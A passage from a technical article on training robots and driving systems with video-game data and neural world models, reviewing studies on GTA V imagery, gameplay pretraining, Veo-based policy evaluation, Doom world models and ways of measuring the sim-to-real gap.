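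Those networks also trained on real photographs. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) tested what a network could learn from labelled game images alone. The network's task was to draw boxes around cars. GTA V records each pixel's depth and object type, and the researchers used these records to fit the boxes without any human labelling. They could also pause the game and capture the same scene in different weather.

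They trained the same type of detector on either game images or Cityscapes, and tested it on 7,481 KITTI photographs. The table gives average precision (in percent), which rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms.

| Labelled training images | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from GTA V | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| 50,000 from GTA V | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| 200,000 from GTA V | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
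| 2,975 from Cityscapes | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found that training on 10,000 game images gave worse results than training on 2,975 real ones, but that game images gave better results once there were about 17 times as many of them as real ones. They concluded that a model learns less from one game image than from one photograph, because light, colour and texture vary less in the game.

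The comparison may also have been unfair to the photographs. The researchers derived the Cityscapes boxes from that dataset's coarse outlines, but the test counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. Training on loose boxes would lower the score even if the photographs were better training material.

### How a game street differs from a real one

Images from GTA V differ from images of a real city in both appearance and content. The appearance gap arises because game surfaces are too clean or too uniform, the lighting is approximate, and the images lack the noise of a real camera sensor. Perfect rendering would close this gap, but it would not change the content gap, which is the difference in which objects occur and where they are. For example, the top of a GTA image is usually sky, while the top of a Cityscapes image is often trees.

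The content gap can help. Cars appear across a much wider area of the image in Johnson-Roberson and colleagues' game data than in Cityscapes, where the recording car's camera mostly captured traffic in the same few places. A detector trained on the game data therefore had less opportunity to learn that cars only appear in certain parts of the image.

*Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists results for networks that learned from GTA labels and were then tested on Cityscapes. A network trained only on GTA scores 37.1. Methods from 2018 and 2019 that also train on unlabelled real photographs, and push the network to treat both kinds of image alike, score between 42.4 and 46.5.

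PatchAlign, the best of these older methods, raises the score for roads from 53.8 to 92.3, for pavements from 15.6 to 51.9 and for cars from 44.1 to 84.3. These three classes account for about two-thirds of the total improvement. Roads and cars are common in both the game and the real images, so the original network had plenty of examples and probably failed because the real ones looked different. The score for people hardly changes, from 59.4 to 58.6.

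The score for trains rises only from 0.1 to 2.2. Cityscapes includes trams in its train class. If the game rarely shows anything like a German tram, someone would have to add trams, because making the two sets of images look alike can't supply the missing examples.

### Making the game look like a photograph

Image translation addresses the appearance gap by converting each game image into something closer to a photograph. A common method trains two networks against each other. The first converts game images, and the second, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. Whenever the discriminator finds a reliable difference, training adjusts the first network to remove it. For example, if real photographs are noisy and game images aren't, the first network learns to add noise.

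The discriminator can also use differences in content, so the translator can learn to add things that appear in the real images. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun, 2021) showed that several earlier methods put trees in the sky when converting GTA images to look like Cityscapes. Others painted a star at the bottom of the image, where the emblem on the recording car's bonnet appears in the real photographs.

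An imaginary tree is worse than an ugly picture if someone wants to train on the result. The labels still come from the game, so the tree's pixels are labelled "sky", and a segmentation network would learn to call some trees sky.

Richter and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the discriminator pieces covering about 7% of each image's area, instead of the usual 30% to 50%. They also matched the pieces, so that the discriminator compared game road with real road and game trees with real trees. These changes made position in the image a much weaker clue to whether a piece was real. They also gave their translator the game's own data on depth, surface direction and material, and penalised it for changing the structure of the scene.

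In 50,000 paired comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the results more realistic than those of earlier methods. Richter and colleagues also used a standard statistical measure of realism but warned that it doesn't separate appearance from content. A translator could get an excellent score by ignoring the game and returning a real Cityscapes photograph.

More realistic images aren't necessarily more useful for training, though. Richter and colleagues highlight as an improvement that their network covers the game's parched hills with greenery to match the German climate. Cityscapes-style labels separate vegetation from terrain, which includes bare soil and grass. If the new greenery looks like bushes on ground that the game labels as terrain, the label becomes wrong even though the picture is more convincing.

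Speed is another limitation. *HyPER-GAN* (2026) gives the 2021 method's speed as about 2 frames per second, at roughly a quarter of full high-definition resolution. At that rate, a million frames would take nearly six days. This is acceptable for a fixed dataset, which is converted only once, but too slow for training a policy that acts in the game and needs a new image after every action. *REGEN* (2025) describes a trade-off in which fast methods make more visual errors and robust ones can't run in real time. Its own method reaches 11 frames per second at full high definition, on a newer graphics card. *HyPER-GAN* trains a small, fast network on the output of a slower translator, and includes real photographs so that the network doesn't simply copy the translator's mistakes.

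### Where game images stand in 2026

Researchers still train on the 24,966 GTA frames that Richter, Vineet and colleagues labelled in 2016, but the usual test has become stricter. A network trained on these frames and no photographs of the target cities must then segment images from several real datasets. *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation* (2026) tests on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also includes ACDC, a set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

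The networks have changed more than the data. Both papers start from foundation models, large networks that have already learned general visual features from huge collections of images. *Hierarchical Prompt Injector* leaves these models frozen and uses the GTA images only to train some small added modules and the part that outputs the labels. So the network has largely learned what real streets look like before it is trained on the game, and it learns from GTA which kinds of region to label "pavement" and which to label "road".

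In 2016 the question was whether game images could substitute for photographs. Now photographs supply most of the visual knowledge and the game supplies cheap labels, so it is harder to credit the game for a good score. This is a sensible use of a game, but it depends much less on the game's realism.

By contrast, *Better than Average* uses the well-established gap between the GTA dataset and Cityscapes as a test case. It trains a segmentation network on GTA images, then uses Cityscapes as unfamiliar data to test how well measures of the network's uncertainty work.

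### Why a key press is not a force

Recorded gameplay is a less obvious source of training data for robots. When a player holds down W, the key press is only an on/off signal, and the game's character controller generates the walking motion. A robot's policy has to output joint positions or torques many times per second, and the recording doesn't contain these values.

Mouse movements have a size, but how far a given movement turns the view depends on the game and the player's settings. The same 5 cm of hand movement might turn the view by 30 degrees in one game and 90 in another.

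Gameplay recordings show how a person's actions relate to what they see and what happens next. A player who wants to go through a door on the left turns left until the door is in the middle of the screen, then moves forward. Researchers hope a network that has learned millions of such connections will need fewer robot demonstrations, even though it has to learn the robot's commands from scratch.

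*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer to robots from 31 video games, including GTA V, Minecraft and Stardew Valley. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, with every key press and mouse movement matched to the video. By comparison, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect DROID, a robot dataset of similar size.

YouTube has far more gameplay, but its videos don't include the players' inputs. Choi and colleagues therefore trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from what happened before and after it. An ordinary policy predicts action $a_t$ from the observations $o$ up to that moment and the earlier actions. The inverse model can also look ahead by a short time $\tau$:

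$$\underbrace{P(a_t \mid o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})}_{\text{policy}} \qquad \underbrace{P(a_t \mid o_{1:t+\tau},\, a_{1:t-1})}_{\text{inverse dynamics model}}$$

If the view swings left over the next few frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. The correlation between predicted and actual horizontal mouse movement rose from 0.11 with no look-ahead to 0.80 with 100 milliseconds of look-ahead.

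Even on a new game, the model needed calibration to predict the size of mouse movements, though not their pattern. On Battlefield 6, a shooter absent from its training data, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.57 with the real movements, but their scale was off by a factor of more than three. After the model received a short sample of play from that game, the scale error nearly disappeared, while the correlation stayed the same.

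Choi and colleagues used the inverse model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube videos. They then pretrained a billion-parameter network on gameplay and fine-tuned it on demonstrations for each robot task. One version used only 259 hours of human-recorded play for pretraining, and another added the YouTube videos. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | No game pretraining | Human-recorded play | With YouTube added |
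|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| SO101, real arm | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The summary of *D2E* reports success rates of 96.6% on LIBERO (manipulation) and 83.3% on CANVAS (navigation), but no single version of the model achieved both. Adding YouTube videos improved navigation but lowered the LIBERO score, which Choi and colleagues attribute to manipulation needing more precise examples. Most of the LIBERO gain came from its long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%.

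The labels may also be less accurate than they appear. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of the inverse model on six games. It matched the keyboard input exactly in only 16% of the 50-millisecond intervals in which either the player or the model did something. The figure rose to 70% when they included intervals in which neither did anything, counting these as correct. They don't know which method *D2E* used for its figures.

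Only the last row of the table involves a real robot, an inexpensive arm that had to put a blue cube in a white box. Each policy had 30 attempts, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three successful attempts. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −12 to +32 percentage points. A test would need around 290 attempts per policy to reliably detect an improvement of this size. The experiment is too small to support Choi and colleagues' claim that it confirms effective transfer to real hardware.

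### A second result in the same simulator

Shan and colleagues continued training InternVLA-A1.5, a model built for robots, on 223 hours of the human recordings from *D2E*, covering 20 games. Given up to a second of play, the model had to predict the player's key and mouse input over the next second. It also had to predict features of the coming video without access to that input, so that it couldn't use the input to work out what would happen.

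They then switched the model back to its normal robot outputs and fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations. No step translated a key press into a motor command. The comparison model got the same robot fine-tuning but no game training.

On LIBERO, successes rose from 1,718 to 1,811 out of 2,000 episodes (85.90% to 90.55%). That increase is too large to come from chance variation between episodes alone. However, Shan and colleagues trained each model only once per group of tasks, and the model with the game stage received 12,400 more training updates. They say that the result doesn't separate the effect of the games from that of the extra training.

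The results on individual tasks are another reason for caution. Success rose on 24 of the 40 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on 6. Successes dropped from 42 to 24 out of 50 when the arm had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, but rose from 35 to 47 when it had to put in alphabet soup and cream cheese. Nothing obvious in GTA V or Stardew Valley would help with cream cheese and interfere with tomato sauce. Large random differences between training runs seem a likelier explanation.

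The two studies also differ on where game pretraining helps most. The gain in *D2E* was largest on LIBERO's long tasks, while Shan and colleagues found a gain of only 2.4 points there and the largest gains on tasks that vary the position or type of object. The studies started from different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they give little support to any particular claim about which skill the games teach.

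LIBERO is also a stylised simulator, so neither result on it is evidence of transfer from video games to the real world.

### A cooking game and a real humanoid

The strongest real-robot evidence comes from a purpose-built game. In *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made Project Kitchen, a virtual-reality cooking game in which players follow recipes using their bare hands. The headset tracks 26 joints in each hand, so the recording contains the path of a real hand through space, which removes much of the problem with key presses.

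A human hand still isn't a robot gripper, so Li and colleagues didn't train the robot to copy the hand's movements. From each grasp they extracted the point where the hand took hold and a sub-goal, which describes where the hand ended up relative to where it began. If the palm is at position $\mathbf{p}_c$ with orientation $\mathbf{R}_c$ when it grasps, and at $\mathbf{p}_r$ near the moment of release, the position part of the sub-goal is

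$$\mathbf{R}_c^{\top}(\mathbf{p}_r - \mathbf{p}_c).$$

This converts the movement into the hand's own frame of reference, for example "30 cm in the direction of the thumb". The result stays the same if the whole kitchen is rotated or the player stands somewhere else. A second part describes how the hand turned.

A small network trained on ten hours of gameplay learned to predict both cues from a single image. For the contact point, it outputs a map of likely places, because an object can have more than one, such as either side of a bowl's rim. The robot's policy takes these predictions as extra input and learns the motor commands from demonstrations on the robot.

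This arrangement also protects the policy from the game's physics. Project Kitchen doesn't simulate liquid. When a player pours, the game moves volume from one container's total to another's. Copying the players' wrist movements might therefore teach a robot to pour in a way that would miss the cup. The policy avoids this error because it learns only where to take hold of the bottle and roughly where to bring it.

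The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a simple two-fingered gripper. Each task had only ten demonstrations. They compared the full method with a policy that had no cues, and with one that had the same cue-prediction network but no game pretraining.

| Policy | Pick and place | Pour | Use a tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 10/20 | 8/20 | 12/20 | 30/60 |
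| Same network, no game pretraining | 11/20 | 8/20 | 9/20 | 28/60 |
| With game pretraining | 14/20 | 12/20 | 15/20 | 41/60 |

The comparison with the second row matters most because it rules out a bigger network as the only reason the policy improved. The gain over that row is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 39. The interval for the gain over the policy with demonstrations only is about 1 to 36. Game pretraining therefore probably helped on these tasks, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, and the intervals don't account for random variation between training runs.

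Game pretraining also helped in a larger set of simulated tests. With five demonstrations per task and the same type of policy as on the robot, the average success rate was 76.4% with game pretraining and 66.3% without it. Removing the contact point lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and removing the sub-goal lowered it by 3.1. Across three types of policy, the advantage over training on demonstrations alone shrank from 10.0 points with five demonstrations to 4.3 points with 50. This is what one would expect if the game mostly teaches what a few more demonstrations would have taught.

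None of the comparison policies was pretrained on hand movements from outside a game, so ten hours of people doing chores in a plain VR kitchen might have worked as well. Li and colleagues argue that recipes and rewards keep people playing, and that players handle objects in more varied ways than scripted simulations do. These reasons concern the cost and variety of the data, and they would hold even if games taught nothing special.

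### Agents that stay inside the game

Other projects aim for agents that can play almost any game. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, builds on the company's Gemini models and follows instructions in 3D games. NVIDIA and its partners released NitroGen the following month. They trained it on about 40,000 hours of public gameplay, choosing videos that show the player's controller on screen so that software could detect which buttons the player pressed. The published tests of both agents took place in virtual worlds. They are evidence that skills carry over from one game to another, but games share conventions that physical settings such as kitchens lack.

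Some companies train agents on gameplay and hope to apply them outside games. One is General Intuition, which split off in 2025 from Medal, an app for sharing game clips. Such clips can also train world models, which are neural networks that generate an environment instead of acting in one.

Melty, a startup that began by modifying games and linking them together, offers Melty Gym, which lets researchers put a robot's control model into an existing game. According to the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak, a demonstration on 13 November 2026 showed humanoids in GTA V trying to open a car door, sit down and drive away, and others working on server racks in a custom-built data centre. The company had not published results on how reliably these skills transfer to real robots.

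Melty's plan is more ambitious than those of Choi, Shan, Li and their colleagues, who all discarded the game's controls before training the robot's own. A humanoid that practises inside GTA V will encounter any shortcuts in the game, such as scripted doors, unless Melty replaces them.

Game data has therefore transferred best where the real system could ignore how things move in the game. Networks trained on GTA images can recognise cars and pedestrians in real photographs, especially when some real images are added to the training data. On one real humanoid, cues about where to grasp an object and where to bring it seem to have helped, though they came from a hand-tracking game that a commercial studio would not have made. Keyboard and mouse recordings from commercial games have so far produced gains almost entirely in simulators. None of these experiments shows a robot learning from a game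 how hard to grip, how to keep its balance or how to time a contact, and a recording of key presses doesn't contain that information.

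## Do worlds generated by neural networks avoid the problem?

Developers can also train a world model on recordings of games or the real world. The model predicts what a robot, car or game character will observe after it acts. Nobody writes its rules for collisions or friction, so it contains no hand-made sliding wall or friction pyramid. But it learns regularities from its recordings, and it gets some of them wrong.

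### Turning recordings into a simulator

To build a world model of a robot arm, engineers record camera images $o$ together with the robot's actions $a$. The network receives the images and actions up to time $t$ and predicts the next image:

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim M_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t}\big).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, until its predictions resemble what the camera recorded next. Because the actions are part of the input, the network should predict different futures from the same starting image depending on whether the arm moves left or right.

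To simulate an attempt, engineers supply a real starting image. The policy chooses an action, the network generates what the camera would see next, and the policy responds to that. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out this loop formally. After the first image, the network works from images it generated itself.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, built from Veo 2, Google DeepMind's general video generator. Veo had already learned from a large collection of videos, and the researchers trained it further on robot recordings so that it could take a sequence of planned robot poses as input. Their robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together as tiles of one picture.

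A world model makes different errors from a physics engine. An engine keeps a list of objects, so it may give a mug the wrong friction, but the mug won't disappear. A video model has no such list, so a mug can vanish when the gripper passes in front of it, and new objects can appear. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one.

Generated worlds are also weak at modelling contact. A physics engine calculates force, even if it uses a crude rule, but video doesn't record force, and a full bottle can look the same as an empty one. A network trained on video may learn only that objects usually rise after fingers close around them. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing world models showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had actually failed. One likely reason is that robot recordings contain many more successful grasps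 than failed ones.

Small errors also build up, because each generated image becomes the basis for the next. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of losing the mug at each frame and runs at 24 frames per second. The mug is still there after eight seconds, the length of each robot test in Veo, in 83% of attempts, but after a full minute in only 24%. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes this accumulation as a reason why generating an interactive world is harder than generating a whole video at once. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model keeps its worlds largely consistent for a few minutes and can recall details from up to a minute earlier.

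The distinction between parametric and structural error is less useful here. A world model has many parameters, but none of them is the friction coefficient, so nobody can measure the right value and enter it. Engineers usually have to find or make recordings that show the correct behaviour and retrain the network.

### An agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is an early example of training a policy inside a learned copy of its environment. The original environment was a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the level.

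The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, based on the current numbers, the player's action and its memory of earlier steps. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers and evolved entirely inside the learned copy of the game.

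In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber say the tricks worked in the generated world because the policy reached situations unlike those in the random recordings, and the network predicted these situations poorly. The policy could also read the second network's memory, which they compare to seeing the internal state of a game engine instead of just the screen.

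Their remedy was to make the copy more random. At each step, the second network gives several possible next moments with a probability $p_k$ for each, and the program picks one. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, changes these probabilities. In simplified form, they become

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. With $\tau = 1$, the chance stays at 10%. With $\tau = 1.3$, it rises to 16%, and with $\tau = 0.1$, it falls to about one in 3.5 billion. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and then ran them in the actual game:

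| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies were nearly perfect in the copy and slightly worse than random moves in the game. At 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. More randomness made the copy harder to exploit, but at 1.30 it also made the level too hard for the agent to learn well.

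The performance gap is smallest at a temperature of 1.30, where the two scores differ by 21 steps. The policy trained at 1.15 has a gap of 174 steps but survives much longer in Doom, so choosing the temperature with the smallest gap would have given a worse policy.

Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game, which is easy with Doom but would be slow with a robot. The target environment was also a video game, so the experiment shows transfer from a copy to the original program, not to the physical world. It is still clear evidence that a policy can exploit a simulator whose rules nobody wrote.

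### Do world models inherit the physics of games?

The copy of Doom reproduced the game's rules, as Ha and Schmidhuber intended. It learned from images and actions alone that walls stop the player and that fireballs travel across the room. It is harder to tell whether a model trained on both games and real video reproduces the games' conventions when it serves as a simulator for robots or cars.

Developers' public descriptions don't give enough detail about training data to show whether generated worlds avoid the problem. The first Genie was trained on thousands of hours of video game footage, according to *Genie (world model)*, an online encyclopaedia entry and so a weak source. Google DeepMind (2024) says only that Genie 2 was trained on a large-scale video dataset. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's announcement of Genie 3 doesn't describe its training data.

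Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, built its driving simulator by further training Genie 3 to generate the output of its cars' cameras and laser scanners. Waymo attributes Genie 3's knowledge to an "extremely large and diverse set of videos" and doesn't mention games. The Genie family of models apparently began with game footage, but that doesn't show how much, if any, was used to train Genie 3.

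If a model did train on games, it could learn their physics without applying it everywhere. Game scenes usually look different from photographs, so the network might learn that characters slide along walls in game scenes and stop in photographic ones. A simulation that started from a real photograph would then behave realistically. Game physics would be more likely to appear in realistic scenes when the model had seen an event mostly in games. Car crashes could be one example, since they are common in games but dashcams seldom record them.

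A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with game footage and one without, and compare how objects move when both start from real photographs. None of these descriptions reports such a test. Physics benchmarks for video models usually test finished models, so they can show that a model's physics is wrong but not that game footage caused the error.

### How often the physics is visibly wrong

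In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) started from 2,486 real videos, each showing a clear physical process such as melting, pouring or cutting. They gave each video's first frame and a caption to five leading video models of 2025, which generated 12,718 videos in total. Ninety people with degrees in science or engineering then looked for physical errors. Two of them checked each video independently, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The table shows the share of videos with at least one error.

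| Model | Third-person view | First-person view |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

In one video, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and then grows as it melts. Breaks in continuity were among the most common errors in both views. In first-person videos, which show hands at work in a kitchen, objects also often appeared or disappeared. This result is more worrying for robotics because a robot's own cameras give a similar view.

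These figures come from scenes that the researchers chose for their physics, so they don't apply to video in general. The annotators also marked only generated videos, so we don't know how many errors they would have reported in real ones. And the models generated video from captions, without a robot's actions as input.

Scale alone may not fix the problem. *PhysVid* (2026) gives results for two sizes of the video model Wan on VideoPhy, a test with 344 descriptions of solids and liquids interacting. The version with 14 billion parameters matched the descriptions better than the one with 1.3 billion, scoring 0.52 against 0.46, but both scored 0.24 for physical common sense. A 1.7-billion-parameter model designed to account for physics scored 0.32 on that measure.

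Other tests compare the videos with physical laws. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested seven video models on three mechanics problems. When the problem depended on an object's centre of mass, the overlap between generated and correct results was close to zero for every model. The models did better at keeping objects moving in a straight line, though the objects' paths still weren't physically plausible. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks, including one that checks whether light bends by the right angle when it enters glass. It found that a video could be coherent from frame to frame and still fail the physical test.

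### Ranking robots inside a generated video

A world model can make many such errors and still rank policies correctly, as long as the errors affect all the policies similarly. Choromanski and colleagues tested this with eight versions of a policy for their two-armed robot. Each version attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, both in Veo and on real robots. People judged whether each generated attempt had succeeded.

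Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce the best policy's performance the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials in total to check Veo's predictions.

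The researchers also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. In a scene with a person's hand near a red block, they told the robot to grab the block quickly, and the generated robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. They don't report how many false alarms Veo produced, so it isn't clear how often the real robot would repeat the dangerous behaviour seen in Veo.

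Several other groups have reported close agreement with real robots. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies, although it reproduced the arm's movements much better than the arm's interactions with objects. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between generated and real results.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 attempts. With only six policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, then generated the remaining images. The policy apparently didn't respond to these images, so errors in them couldn't affect its actions. If the actions came from real attempts, someone had to run the robot first, which a simulator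 is largely meant to avoid.

*DreamTrue* also used action sequences from existing policies, 240 of them, and compared the generated outcomes with those in a physics simulator. For the older world models, the line that best fits the results is

$$\text{generated success rate} = 0.919 \times \text{reference rate} + 0.087.$$

By this line, a policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own model nearly removed this bias and reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But a world model that perfectly matched the physics simulator would reproduce any mistakes the simulator makes.

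World models also trade accuracy for speed, much as a physics engine does with a longer time step. Many of them start each image as random noise and clean it up over several passes, and fewer passes take less time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. With only two passes, a policy called Octo did better than another called OpenVLA in the models whose internal representation had learned only to reconstruct images, although OpenVLA did better on a real robot. The order was still correct in two models whose representation was designed to be predictable over time.

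Most of these studies use a language model that can interpret video to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag about 90% of first-person videos with errors that untrained viewers readily noticed, which suggests some caution about this method. Judging whether a cup ended up in a box is easier than judging physics, but a model that misses the cup passing through the gripper will count that attempt as a success.

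The larger limitation is that ranking policies doesn't test what happens when they train in the model. Choromanski and colleagues' policies had learned from people operating real robots, so they had no chance to discover Veo's errors. A policy that trains inside a world model gets millions of chances to find them, as the Doom agent did. Even for ranking, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that exploits its faults. A correlation of 0.98 among policies that never trained in the model is therefore weak evidence that training in it is safe.

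Developers intend to use world models for training. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested whether worlds generated by Genie 3 could suit future training by having a version of SIMA pursue goals in them. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's latest world model, presents synthetic training data as a near-term use and complete training environments as a long-term one.

### Known quirks or unknown ones

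Supporters of learned simulators argue that people can't write rules for everything a robot or car will meet. Choromanski and colleagues point out that a conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object, struggles with people, cloth and liquids, and can take months to match visually to a real scene. A video model handles all of these in the same way. Waymo's engineers can ask for a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street with floating furniture. They can also send the simulated car down a route the real car never drove, where a scanned reconstruction of a recorded drive starts to break down.

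Learned simulators can also improve from their failures. Ha and Schmidhuber propose running the policy in the actual environment, adding the results to the recordings, and training both networks again. An agent that tries to put out a fireball in Doom gets burned, and the next version of the copy can learn from that. As with the mug handle, though, the policy won't try useful behaviour that wrongly looks bad in the copy. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the agent for visiting situations that the copy predicts poorly.

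The opposing view is that generated worlds replace known quirks with unknown ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that in a learned environment "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Habitat's users could read about the sliding rule and turn it off with one setting. A world model has no list of its conventions, and retraining it to remove one error may introduce another.

Errors are also hardest to check in rare situations, where learned simulators are most useful. Engineers can compare a generated traffic jam with thousands of recorded ones, but they have few recordings, if any, of a driverless car meeting a tornado. Waymo's announcement showed striking examples but, as The Decoder notes, included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Robot Data Factory* that robot learning is short of validated physical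 experience with measured outcomes, and that more data or larger models won't make up for the shortage.

The evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about training in generated worlds and the supporters' claim that these worlds can rank policies, at least for short tasks and ordinary policies. Some developers combine neural and conventional simulators. OmniDreams, a world model for driving, generates what the car's sensors would detect, while a conventional simulator called AlpaSim handles the traffic and physics. This should confine most of the network's mistakes to the simulated sensor data, though the other cars still follow rules that AlpaSim's builders chose.

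## How can a gap be found before deployment?

Some tests for a gap need only a computer, while others need recordings from a real robot or a full set of real trials. The tests catch different errors, and passing all of them doesn't prove that a simulator is safe to train in.

### Replaying a real robot's actions

An engineer can record what a real robot did, feed the same actions to the simulator from the same starting state, and measure how far the simulated robot drifts from the recording. Aljalbout and colleagues call the average squared difference the offline replay error:

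$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $s_t$ is the state after step $t$. If the state is just a position, the term inside the sum is the squared distance between the simulated and real robots.

On the carpet described earlier, LoCoBot moves 22 cm per step, but the simulator predicts 25 cm. The drift is 3 cm after one step and 60 cm after twenty steps, which gives a replay error of about 1,290 cm², or a typical drift of 36 cm. A five-step recording gives a replay error of 99 cm². The simulator's fault is the same in both cases, so replay errors are only comparable between recordings of similar length.

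Replay can use old recordings, so it doesn't require new runs on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest it for cases where running a new policy on the robot would be too expensive or dangerous. It is good at exposing wrong friction values, late commands and weak motors, but it only tests situations that occur in the recording. If the robot stayed in the middle of every corridor, the replay error will be tiny even in a simulator that lets robots slide along walls when they hit them.

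Replay can also raise false alarms, because the replayed robot can't correct its course the way a policy that uses feedback can. When a ball lands on the rim of a cup, a difference of a millimetre determines which side it falls on, so even an excellent simulator may soon diverge from the recording. The recording may also be wrong, as it was when DeXtreme's tracking system misplaced the cube.

### Moving the policy to a second simulator

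Another test is to run the finished policy in a simulator with a different physics engine. If its score drops sharply, the policy probably relied on something that the two simulators don't share. For example, a policy that relies on the extra friction a friction pyramid allows along its diagonals should do worse in an engine that uses a round friction cone.

Rebuilding the scene for the other engine can introduce differences of its own. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) released over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes that run in MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and ManiSkill. They checked, among other things, whether objects stay still when nothing touches them. The pass rate for their hand-made rooms was 100% in MuJoCo and 92.5% in Isaac Sim, where they tested only a subset of their scenes. A robot that fails in the second simulator may therefore have been reaching for an object that was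 already moving.

A drop in score between simulators doesn't show which one is wrong. If the score doesn't drop, the simulators may share an error. Bullet, ODE and PhysX have all used friction pyramids, so a policy could exploit the pyramid in all three and still fail on a robot. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.978 between success rates in its world model and in RoboTwin across five policies, but RoboTwin is also a simulator, so the result doesn't show how well either one predicts success on a real robot.

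### Switching off one suspected quirk

If engineers suspect that a policy relies on a quirk of the simulator, they can test the same policy with and without the quirk while keeping everything else fixed, as researchers did with Habitat's sliding rule. A large change in the score shows that the policy depends on the quirk.

Kim and colleagues ran tests of this kind on π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. When they blocked the camera on the robot's wrist, its success rate at picking up objects fell to 2%. Blocking the other camera reduced it to 20%, while changing the lighting made little difference. They also varied the wording of the instruction. With phrases that were common in the robot dataset DROID, an older model called π0 came within 1 percentage point of π0.5, but with other phrases it was 14 points behind. A benchmark that used only one wording could therefore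 make π0.5 look much better than π0 or hardly better, depending on the wording.

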